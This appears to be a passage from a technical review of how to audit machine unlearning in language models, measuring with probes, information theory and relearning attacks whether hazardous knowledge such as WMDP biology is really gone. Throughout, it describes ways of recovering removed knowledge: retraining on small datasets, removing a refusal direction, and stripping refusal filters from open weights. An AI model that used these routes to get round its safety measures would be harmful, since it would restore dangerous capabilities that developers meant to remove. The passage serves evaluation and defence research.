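Deeb and Roger report this control only for the birthdays, but it is also needed for WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Retraining on multiple-choice questions could teach a model this trick even if the questions share no facts. Some of the accuracy regained on WMDP may therefore come from test-taking skill.

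On the birthdays themselves, retraining recovered much of the original accuracy after RMU, but less than 35% of it after the other two methods. Even guessing earns a substantial score on this scale. If the original model was right almost every time, the control's 31.2% accuracy would count as a recovery of about 31%, so the two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in the original training. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

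A small flaw in the data also affected the birthday result. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names appeared twice in the data with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. Once the researchers replaced the duplicates, retraining mostly failed to recover it for two of the three methods.

### From accuracy to bits

Deeb and Roger also tested a case where they knew the information was still present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was right 98% of the time. They applied unlearning only to the second half, leaving the first half unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on other birthdays the model was supposed to keep. After retraining on separate birthdays, accuracy on the forget set rose to 83%.

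The conversion used earlier for RMU's scores turns these accuracies into a rough estimate of V-information. With four equally likely answers, the gain over the base rate for a predictor that is right with probability a is

2 + a·log₂ a + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/3)

Out of a possible 2 bits per question, the model's ordinary answers, at 35% accuracy, give 0.04 bits of usable information, and its answers after a short retraining, at 83%, give 1.07 bits. An audit of the ordinary answers alone would have found about a thirtieth of the usable information that retraining revealed. The control's 31.2% accuracy corresponds to only 0.014 bits.

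The estimate of 1.07 bits assumes that the extractor can match its confidence to its accuracy, which it could learn to do from other questions. The estimate is cautious because it uses the same confidence for every question. A model that answered 77% of the questions correctly with full confidence, and guessed the rest with equal probability on every option, would also score 83% but would gain about 1.55 bits. With 157 test questions, sampling error alone gives the cautious estimate a range of about 0.9 to 1.3 bits.

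The formula needs a different baseline on WMDP, because choosing the longest answer yields about 0.15 bits by the same calculation but requires no knowledge of biology. An auditor could let the blind predictor see the lengths of the options, so that only information beyond length counts.

### What different budgets recover

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, varied the amount and source of the retraining data. They made the language model Yi-6B unlearn a forget set of research abstracts and computer code through 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. The table shows its accuracy on the same set after retraining, with the amount of retraining data given as a share of the forget set's size.

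| Amount of retraining data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

With a budget of 10%, the same model's knowledge can appear either almost fully recoverable or completely absent, depending on the source of the retraining examples. A certificate of absence therefore has to state both the source and the number of examples.

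It is less clear how much of the recovery is memory of the deleted text. At 100%, the figure in the first column includes what the extractor taught the model, because the extractor retrains it on the same text that the test covers. The unrelated text can't teach the model the deleted passages, but unlearning had badly damaged the model's general ability, and retraining on almost any text would help repair it. A language model can predict much of an abstract it has never read, so without a reference model there is no way to tell how much of the 65.7% is ordinary skill with language.

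In the experiment by Xu, Yue and colleagues, retraining the model raised accuracy to 78.2%. They also tried rephrased prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision, but none of these raised accuracy above 0.03%. An auditor limited to those four methods would have passed the model.

A model can also resist retraining because unlearning has left it useless. With more aggressive unlearning, retraining on the whole forget set brought forget-set accuracy to only 2.1%, but retain-set accuracy was also just 1.8%. V-information about the deleted text may really be low for such a model.

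Xu, Yue and colleagues describe one result as seemingly irreversible without such damage. A method that changes only the most influential weights reduced accuracy on the forget set to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a second setting, retraining on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. But neither test used text from the forget set, which was by far the most effective source in the table.

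The training settings matter as much as the data. Some developers try to harden a model so that retraining works poorly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a score for how well unlearning holds on WMDP's biology questions. After retraining with 60 samples, the score was 0.37 for NPO alone and 0.64 for NPO with a hardening method called BECON. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) gives reason for caution about such results. The researchers retrained several unlearned models on 1,020 biology questions for up to 510 steps and tested them on 255 others. Some methods slowed the recovery, but only at low learning rates, and none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of rates. However, the original model's accuracy was 51%, not far above the 46% from choosing the longest answer, so this test too may partly measure a model's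 use of that shortcut.

A family that includes only one learning rate can therefore give a falsely low value. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses the same setting for every model, five passes through 50 documents, so it presents its results as a ranking rather than a level of robustness. Even a ranking can depend on the budget, as it did for PARS and NPO on TOFU.

Comparisons also need models with similar accuracy before retraining, because retraining can recover little if the unlearning method removed little. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that had almost the same accuracy on the forget set before retraining. It applies Deeb and Roger's test to every saved checkpoint and finds that adding its own method, MCU, lowers accuracy after retraining.

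*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses the same division of facts but trains for much longer, 100 epochs. Training that long is reasonable only because the test facts are separate from the training facts. But a fifth of the 144 biology questions is only about 29, and accuracy near chance on 29 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

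### Reference models that never learned

An auditor can also retrain a reference model in the same way and subtract its result, instead of dividing the facts. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) does this for image classifiers that have unlearned one class of object. The extractor has no real images and can change only the classifier's last layer. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the reference model, which was trained without the class. Recovery up to the reference model's level reflects how easily any good set of visual features can pick out a new class.

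The reference model must lack the knowledge being tested for. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by inserting features from the original model into a middle layer of the resulting models, without retraining them. One method was to retrain without the forgotten class, birds, starting from a network already trained on a much larger set of images. When the features were inserted, this model's accuracy on birds rose from zero to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that features from the earlier training had survived. Such a model would be a poor reference for testing whether a network can recognise birds.

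The inserted features come from a model that knows the class, so recovery doesn't show that the unlearned model could produce them itself. Only one unlearning method showed no recovery at any layer, and it resets some of the network's layers. The reset may have deleted the information, or it may only have left the later layers unable to use the inserted features.

For hazardous biology, a proper reference requires training a language model from scratch without the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models with 6.9 billion parameters, along with an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the original training documents.

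Deep Ignorance fine-tuned models on research papers related to WMDP's biology questions, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove this knowledge resisted learning it more than ten times as long as models protected by safeguards added after training. Since the papers contain relevant facts, fine-tuning on them teaches new knowledge as well as recovering what a model already had. A filtered model shows how fast a model improves from teaching alone, so if an unlearned model improves much faster, it probably still had some of the knowledge.

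The clearest evidence came from fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which can't teach specialised virology. The filtered models got no better at the biology questions. But the protection quickly failed in models treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts the activations for harmful text. The knowledge these models recovered must already have been in their weights.

Filtered models are also an imperfect baseline for absent knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the biology classifier from this project catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A model trained on data filtered this way would have seen some hazardous text and missed some harmless biology. The filtered models could also answer well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. None of the defences withstood an extractor who combined such passages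 with fine-tuning.

### Slow to learn is not the same as ignorant

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured the loss on medical text, which is close to a conditional V-entropy. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The figure for document filtering was about 1/30. They also found token filtering ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

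In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the fine-tuning budget as the number of tokens of medical research a model needs before its log loss on such text falls to that of an unfiltered model. Their method trains on filtered data, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step that raises the loss on medical documents. They applied RMU to an already filtered model, so the RMU result shows what RMU adds to filtering.

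| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

The filtered model here needed only 100,000 tokens to catch up, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that theirs resisted training on up to 305 million. The models and filters differ, but the choice of target probably explains much of the gap. A model can reduce its average loss on medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts that a question tests. A token budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the certificate also specifies the target.

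At 1 billion parameters, the DETER model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as the model trained only on filtered data. Suppression made its weights a worse starting point for learning medicine. The gap can't reflect a 20-fold difference in medical knowledge, because both models had ordinary training on the same filtered corpus, and only the DETER model had also processed the medical documents. If fine-tuning were limited to 1 million tokens, the family for the DETER model would fall short of the unfiltered model's loss, while the family for the filtered model would reach it. This difference is useful for security because it makes extraction harder. But it measures how much fine-tuning is needed to acquire the knowledge, whether from the weights or from the new data, and needing a lot doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

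The 2.09 million tokens needed to overcome DETER are still few compared with the original training. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens for the largest, so overcoming DETER takes about 0.01% as many.

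## An audit that compares a model before and after unlearning

Retraining attacks are slow, and each one tests only one training budget. Goel and colleagues propose a faster audit for a developer who has received a deletion request and still has the original model. The auditor feeds the same texts to the model before and after unlearning, and measures how much information both sets of activations contain about whether a text belongs to the forget set.

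### Dividing information between two models

The audit uses partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010 to divide the information that two sources provide about a target. Let B be the original model's activations for a text and U the unlearned model's activations for the same text. The target Y is 1 if the text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. The information about Y then has four parts:

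- information unique to B
- information unique to U
- redundant information, which either source provides alone
- synergistic information, which only the two together provide

If B and U each contain a copy of Y, the information is entirely redundant. If B and U each contain one of two independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when the bits differ, it is entirely synergistic. In general,

I(Y;B) = unique to B + redundant

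I(Y;U) = unique to U + redundant

I(Y;B,U) = unique to B + unique to U + redundant + synergistic

These three equations have four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. Researchers have proposed several definitions of redundancy. Goel and colleagues call the redundant part residual knowledge and the part unique to B unlearned knowledge. Unlearning doesn't change B, so successful unlearning reduces residual knowledge and increases unlearned knowledge by the same amount.

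### Two probes that have to agree

For redundancy, they adopt a definition from Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*, who built it on V-information. One predictor from the family V reads B and another reads U, and the two must give the same probabilities for every text:

residual knowledge = H(Y) − min ½[loss of f₁ on B + loss of f₂ on U], with f₁(B) = f₂(U)

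Goel and colleagues use logistic regression on the final layer's activations, which is the log-linear family for a target with two values. Because the predictors agree, they have the same loss, and that loss can't be lower than the best loss in V for either source alone. If V can express the base rate, it follows that

residual knowledge ≤ the smaller of I_V(B→Y) and I_V(U→Y)

Residual knowledge is therefore at most the V-information in the unlearned model, and it can be much less. Suppose half the texts are in English and half in French, and membership can be determined from B only for the English texts and from U only for the French ones. With balanced classes, B and U each provide 0.5 bits about membership, but for different texts. Residual knowledge is then zero, although anyone with the unlearned model can still identify half of the forget set.

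Requiring predictors to agree exactly is too strict in practice. Kleinman and colleagues tested a case in which one source determines the target and the other very occasionally gets it wrong. The two sources intuitively share about 0.99 bits, but predictors that must agree exactly can extract nothing. The researchers therefore allow some disagreement and penalize it by β times the average difference between the predictions. With β = 15, they estimated 0.984 bits.

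The result then depends on β. With no penalty, the formula gives the average of the two V-informations, so a model that had lost everything would still score half of the original model's V-information. A heavy penalty prevents this, but Kleinman and colleagues found that starting with one can make both predictors output a constant. Constant predictors agree perfectly and extract zero bits, which an auditor could mistake for perfect unlearning. Kleinman and colleagues avoid this by raising β slowly during training.

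### What the audit found

Goel and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, using Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The table shows the results for Llama 8B on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a retrained model, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
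|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

If the two classes are equally common, a predictor that extracts 0.41 bits and is equally confident about every text is correct about 86% of the time. The equivalent figures are 79% for NPO, 67% for RMU and 53% for the retrained model. The methods ranked in the same order for all three model families on both benchmarks.

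By definition, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to I(Y;B), the information in the original model, so every row should have the same sum. Instead the sum rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and that difference of 0.26 bits is as large as NPO's entire residual knowledge. Random error is unlikely to explain it, because Gemma and Qwen show the same pattern. At least one of the two columns therefore doesn't measure what the definitions describe.

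Goel and colleagues also checked whether residual knowledge predicts the success of two attacks. One fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes from its activations a direction associated with refusing to answer. For comparison, they used Min-K%++, a membership inference attack that uses a model's output probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data.

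| Model family | Fine-tuning: residual knowledge | Fine-tuning: Min-K%++ | Direction removal: residual knowledge | Direction removal: Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The paper labels these figures correlations but describes them in the text as regression coefficients. If they are correlations, the 0.60 for Llama means residual knowledge accounts for 36% of the variation in fine-tuning success. If they are regression coefficients, their size depends on the scale of each measure, so the comparison with Min-K%++ is hard to interpret.

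Either way, the association is useful because it links a low-compute log-linear measurement to extractors well outside the log-linear family. An auditor could use it to decide which models to attack first. It doesn't identify a level of residual knowledge below which attacks fail, and the ranking may not hold for other targets. RMU has the least residual knowledge here, but it leaked more hazardous biology than NPO or SimNPO when Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders to write out the answers.

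The same two probes can also flag individual questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of membership that they give for a question, its risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

The score is high when both probes are confident and agree. A question about the invented author Xin Lee Williams had probabilities of 0.92 before unlearning and 0.85 after, and scored 0.82. One about Hsiao Yun-Hwa had 0.95 before and 0.17 after, and scored 0.12. When the model treated with RMU declined to answer high-risk questions, its forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.83. But a refusal could reveal to the person asking that the developer had deleted something about that author, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal filter.

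### What a retrained model should score

Goel and colleagues list as a limitation that the audit tests only for membership, not for the content of the deleted texts. The choice of comparison texts is also a problem. The paper's examples contrast questions about forgotten authors with questions about retained ones, but the original model trained on both, so its training did not distinguish the two groups. A probe can still learn which authors are in the forget set by recognising names it has already seen with each label. Because the names are in the questions, it should be able to do the same with a retrained model.

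This makes the retrained model's 0.002 bits surprising, because the original model apparently contains at least 0.63 bits. A score near zero would make sense if the comparison texts resembled the forget set and neither model had trained on them. The original model would then be familiar only with the forget set, while the retrained model would be familiar with neither group of texts.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that retrained models usually score well above zero. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), linear probes recognised a forgotten class 98.2% of the time from the original model's features and 45.1% from those of a model that had never trained on it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports six such comparisons, in which probes on retrained models were right between 30% and 85% of the time. In one, probes did better on the retrained model (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%).

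Text has the same problem, because forget texts often differ from the comparison texts in subject or date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that if every training text predates 2023 and every comparison text is later, an attacker can separate them by date without using the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested recent membership benchmarks with simple classifiers that have no access to the model under attack, and found severe differences of this kind in most of them.

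A retrained model's score should therefore equal the information the family can extract from differences between the texts themselves, plus any signal from the model's familiarity with the retained texts. The score could be close to 1 bit if only one group of texts is about Harry Potter. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) deals with this by repeating the whole audit on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data, and counting only accuracy above the blind model's as evidence of membership.

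### Enough to fail a model but not to pass it

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, since training may not find the best pair of predictors. They argue that this is a practical strength, because a high score is enough to fail a model even if the true amount is higher. The argument is sound as long as the score can't come from the subject of the texts and the penalty for disagreement is strong enough.

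A low score does not show that the knowledge is absent. RMU's score is 0.08 bits, but the true value could be much higher, and the score covers only log-linear predictors on the final layer. Residual knowledge also leaves out any information unique to the unlearned model. RMU pushes the activations for forget texts towards a distant point, which could give an extractor a new way to recognise them. An auditor should therefore report I_V(U→Y), which includes such signals, as well as residual knowledge. Although the paper suggests that residual knowledge near zero could serve as a certificate, it also says that the researchers are "unable to provide certified guarantees for the unlearning process".

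The paper supports its use of probes with Fano's inequality, which relates a predictor's error rate to mutual information. With Z for the activations, it appears there as

P(error) ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − log 2) / log 2

When Y has two values, H(Y) is at most log 2, so the right-hand side is never above zero. The inequality is then true of every predictor and rules nothing out. The correct form for two values, in bits, is

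h(P(error)) ≥ H(Y) − I(Y;Z), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the classes are balanced and a probe misclassifies 10% of new texts. Since h(0.1) is 0.47, the activations must contain at least 0.53 bits about membership, which is a good reason to fail the model. To pass a model, the auditor would need to know that the mutual information is low. If it were 0.08 bits, every predictor would be wrong at least a third of the time. But the 0.08 bits in the table is a lower estimate for one family of predictors, so it can't be substituted for I(Y;Z).

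### Measuring the distance from a retrained model

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) compare the unlearned model with a retrained one instead of looking for overlap with the original. To show why output tests are inadequate, they first altered only the last layer of an image classifier so that it stopped naming one class. This took 6.2 seconds and left intact everything the earlier layers had learned. Yet on a membership inference test, the altered model came closer to a retrained model than any of the five real unlearning methods.

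Their measure is the information difference index, or IDI. At each layer, they estimate the information about whether an image belongs to the forget set, then add up the differences:

IDI = Σ(I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ(I_original − I_retrained)

A score of 0 means the unlearned model has the same total as the retrained model, and 1 means it has the same total as the original. The paper calls the quantity mutual information but estimates it by training a copy of the network's remaining layers from scratch. The result is therefore the information that a network of that design can extract, which is closer to V-information.

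On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers tested 12 methods of removing one class. All of them made the model fail on at least 98% of that class's images, but their IDI scores ranged from −0.349 to 1.014. SALUN, which fine-tunes the most influential weights, scored 0.936, so it left nearly all the information in place.

The retrained model had never seen the forget class, but it contained a lot of information about it and would fail an audit that required zero bits. An attack that used its activations identified forget images 94.89% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the original. The IDI of an untrained network with random weights, −1.281, also implies that the retrained model contained a lot of information. Since the untrained network can't contain a negative amount, the retrained model must contain at least 1.281/2.281, or 56%, of the original's total.

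A negative IDI means that the unlearned model contains less information than the retrained one, often because unlearning has damaged it. Jeon and colleagues therefore warn against relying on IDI alone. Summing across layers can also hide a leak. An excess of 0.2 bits at one layer and a deficit of 0.2 bits at another give an IDI of zero, but an extractor could still use the first layer. To certify that the knowledge is absent, an audit would need to check the largest excess at any layer.

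When no retrained model is available, the paper suggests using another unlearned model as the reference. This leaves the ranking of methods unchanged but shifts the zero point. On CIFAR-100, one method scored 0.064 relative to the retrained model and −0.245 relative to a fine-tuned substitute. A substitute is therefore good enough for choosing between methods, but not for deciding whether a method has removed enough information.

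When the forget set is a random selection of images from every class, no class is removed entirely, so Jeon and colleagues measure information about each forgotten image's correct class instead of its membership. This target is closer to what an auditor of factual knowledge needs.

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) apply the same kind of comparison to facts in language models. They run the original model on a question and its answer, replacing the activations at one layer with those of a retrained model. They record how far the log probability of the answer's key words falls, then repeat this with the unlearned model's activations. If the retrained model's activations lower the log probability by 4 and the unlearned model's by 1, that layer counts as 25% erased. The overall score averages these percentages across layers, giving more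 weight to layers where the retrained model's activations cause a larger drop.

The audit uses the original model's later layers as a single fixed predictor that can already decode the facts, so no probe can learn the answers during the audit. On TOFU, models that had never seen 10% of the forget set scored between 0.10 and 0.15, and models that had never seen half of it scored between 0.46 and 0.50. The score also separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it almost perfectly (0.971, where 0.5 is chance). But a high score shows only that this one predictor can't decode the facts from the activations, and another predictor might be able to.

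### Conditioning instead of subtracting

Subtracting a reference model's V-information can cancel out a real leak. Suppose half of an audit's four-choice questions are guessable from their wording, and the other half require the deleted facts. The reference model's activations reveal only the answers to the guessable half. Unlearning has damaged the unlearned model's ability to use clues in the wording, but its activations still reveal every deleted fact. Each model provides an average of 1 bit per question, so the difference is zero.

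Hewitt and colleagues noticed the same problem in research on grammar and proposed conditional V-information as the solution. Here R stands for the reference model's activations:

I_V(U→Y | R) = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|R,U)

The auditor trains one probe on R and another on R and U together, then compares their losses. In the example, R alone leaves an average uncertainty of 1 bit, and adding U removes all of it. The conditional V-information is therefore 1 bit, which equals the size of the leak.

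If the family includes predictors that ignore R, conditional V-information is never lower than the plain difference, because H_V(Y|R,U) can't exceed H_V(Y|U). For ordinary mutual information, partial information decomposition shows how the two measures differ. The plain difference equals the information unique to U minus the information unique to R. Conditional mutual information equals the information unique to U plus the synergistic part, so information that only the reference model has doesn't reduce it.

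Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo, using its plain word representations as the baseline and parts of speech as the target. Subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer that uses context and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning on it gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the plain word representations already provided.

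### Control tasks

A reference model shows what a probe can extract without the deleted knowledge. Without one, a control task can at least show how much the probe can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced control tasks for research on grammar. The researcher gives each word a random label, such as "verb" for every occurrence of "table", and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

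Goel and colleagues' audit could use a control of this kind. An auditor would divide the retained authors at random into two groups, train a probe to tell the groups apart using some of the questions about each author, and test it on the rest. If the probe separated the random groups as well as it separates forgotten authors from retained ones, it would only be recognising names.

Selectivity has its own weakness, because the activations may contain exactly what the control task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was 74.48% accurate on random labels, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite ranking. The paper's explanation is that activations identify the word, so a capable probe can learn any labelling of words. Low selectivity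 therefore doesn't show that the real property is missing from the activations.

The control also has to match the shortcut the auditor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning had activations that would help it solve a task. Earlier steps help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a step's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among steps at the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Similarly, an auditor who suspects a probe relies on subject matter could shuffle membership labels within each subject.

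### What a comparison requires

Comparing the audited model with a reference model removes the contribution of anything they share, such as clues in the wording, differences in subject, and whatever the probe learns from its own training questions. The reference model must lack the knowledge being tested but otherwise resemble the audited model in design and training. If it is weaker in general, the audited model's greater general ability looks like retained knowledge. Several reference models would be better than one, because models trained on the same data from different random starting points also differ in what a probe can extract.

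The predictive family must still be small enough to avoid saturation. If it can extract the full 2 bits from both models, the difference is zero regardless of how much knowledge the unlearned model retains. Conditioning on the reference model's activations doesn't help, because in that case they leave no uncertainty to remove.

Subtraction also weakens Goel and colleagues' argument for failing a model. Each trained probe gives a lower bound on V-information, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. Suppose the unlearned model's probe gives 0.40 bits and the reference model's gives 0.10, so the apparent leak is 0.30 bits. If better training would raise the reference model's figure to 0.40 and leave the other unchanged, the difference would be zero.

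## How much data a certificate would need

To sign a certificate of absence, an auditor needs an upper bound on V-information, a number of bits that no predictor in the family V can exceed. The bound must also account for the limited number of questions tested. For WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, Xu and colleagues' general theorem leaves a margin of error of about 1 bit out of a possible 2.

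### Why a failed probe gives only a lower bound

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, divide a trained probe's loss on test questions into four parts:

test loss = H(Y|X) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor. ε₁ is the extra loss from using only predictors in V, so H(Y|X) + ε₁ is the conditional V-entropy. ε₂ is the extra loss because training did not find the best predictor in V. ε₃ is sampling error, the gap between the loss on these test questions and the true average. If the auditor knows H_V(Y), subtracting the test loss from it gives

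estimated V-information = I_V(X→Y) − ε₂ − ε₃

ε₂ is never negative, so apart from sampling error the estimate is too low. If a probe reports 0.05 bits and ε₂ is 0.4, the true value is about 0.45.

This is no obstacle to failing a model. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that V-information is at most the mutual information, so whatever a probe extracts is really in the activations. (This assumes that V can express the base rate.)

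To pass a model, the auditor has to limit both errors by finding the lowest loss that any member of V achieves on the questions and knowing how far losses on a sample can stray from their true averages. Auditors usually limit the sampling error with a uniform bound, which covers every member of V at once. A bound for one predictor chosen in advance would not be enough to bound V-information from both above and below, because the auditor picks the predictor that does best on the sample, and it does well there partly by chance.

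### Finding the best predictor

For log-linear predictors, the average log loss is a convex function of the weights, so any point where the slope is zero is the best possible. An auditor can even prove that training has come close enough. If w is the current weight vector and w* the best one, convexity gives

loss(w) − loss(w*) ≤ (length of the slope at w) × (distance from w to w*)

If the family limits the weight vector to a length of 50, two such vectors are at most 100 apart. A slope of 0.0001 then guarantees that the loss is within 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, of the lowest possible in the family.

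There is generally no such proof for neural networks, because training can stop at a point where the slope is zero but a much better predictor exists elsewhere. Pimentel and colleagues warn that for a family as expressive as the whole of BERT, ε₂ may be much larger than ε₁. The measured value would then depend mainly on how well training went. Fine-tuning is harder still, because finding the best member of that family may require a particular choice of examples, order and learning rate. More test questions reduce ε₃ but not ε₂, so for these families the auditor may have no useful upper bound however much data they have.

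### The theorem and WMDP

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues covers families in which every log probability lies between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V(X→Y) − Î_V(X→Y)| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

N is the number of independent questions. Î_V is the V-information on the sample, calculated with the predictors in V that do best on those same questions. Papers on V-information usually don't report this quantity. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, train a probe on one set of questions and measure its loss on another.

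R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family V, which *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes as the family's ability to fit random labels. If a coin toss assigns +1 or −1 to each question, R_N is how strongly the log probabilities of the best-matching predictor in V match those signs, averaged over repeated rounds of tosses. R_N shrinks as questions are added if the family has a single predictor, which can match the signs only by luck, but it stays large if the family can fit any pattern.

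The limit B is needed because a predictor can have a very large loss on one question if it gives the right answer a probability near zero. If all probabilities stay above 0.01, B is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.025.

For WMDP, N is 3,668, the count that Li and colleagues published and Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, part of a library of AI tests, repeats. (An early draft had 4,157.) The second term of the theorem, which covers sampling, is then

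2 × 6.64 × √(2 × 3.69/3,668) ≈ 0.60 bits

To illustrate the complexity term, suppose R_N is 5/√N nats. Then 4R_N is 0.33 nats, or about 0.48 bits. The table also shows the result of certifying each subject separately.

| Questions | Number | Sampling term (bits) | Complexity term (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 408 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| Biology | 1,273 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
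| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| All of WMDP | 3,668 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.1 |

Even if the sample V-information were exactly zero, the auditor could certify only that log-linear predictors extract at most 1.1 bits per question. An extractor that answers 83% of the questions correctly gains roughly that much, by the earlier conversion. Zephyr-7B's answers to the biology questions provided only about 0.48 bits before unlearning. The chemistry figure rules out nothing because it is above 2 bits, the most that a four-option question can hold.

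The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Reducing the sampling term to 0.1 bits takes about 130,000 questions, and reducing the total margin to 0.1 bits takes about 420,000. A total margin of 0.01 bits would take about 42 million. *Data Checklist* uses a threshold of 0.01 bits with no error bound. That is adequate for describing a particular dataset, which is its purpose, but it says that conclusions about the underlying distribution would need bounds like the one above.

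A test can also have too few items to fail any model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares a model's scores on items it should have forgotten with its scores on control items that it never learned. With m forgotten items and n controls, the smallest p-value its rank test can produce is one divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With three forgotten items and two controls, that minimum is 1/10, so the test cannot detect leftover knowledge at the usual 5% level, however much the model has kept. Adding controls takes little compute because the model only has to process them, not learn and unlearn them. But having enough items to reach the 5% level does not ensure that the test will catch a leak of any particular size.

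### Sharper bounds

Much of the 1.1-bit margin comes from the theorem's generality. The theorem allows log probabilities to range from −B to B, but a log probability is never above zero. The true range is therefore half as wide, which reduces the sampling term from 0.60 to 0.30 bits. The theorem also allows for error in estimating H_V(Y), but an auditor who randomly shuffles the four options knows this entropy is exactly 2 bits, provided V includes the predictor that gives each letter 25%.

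A larger saving comes from dropping one of the theorem's two directions. It limits overestimates and underestimates alike, whereas a certificate of absence only has to rule out an underestimate. Let f̂ be the best predictor on the sample and f* the best on the whole distribution. On the sample, f̂ has at most the loss of f*. If the loss of f̂ is above the true conditional V-entropy, the loss of f* must be at least as far above it. But f* is one fixed predictor that does not depend on the sample, so the auditor no longer needs a uniform bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

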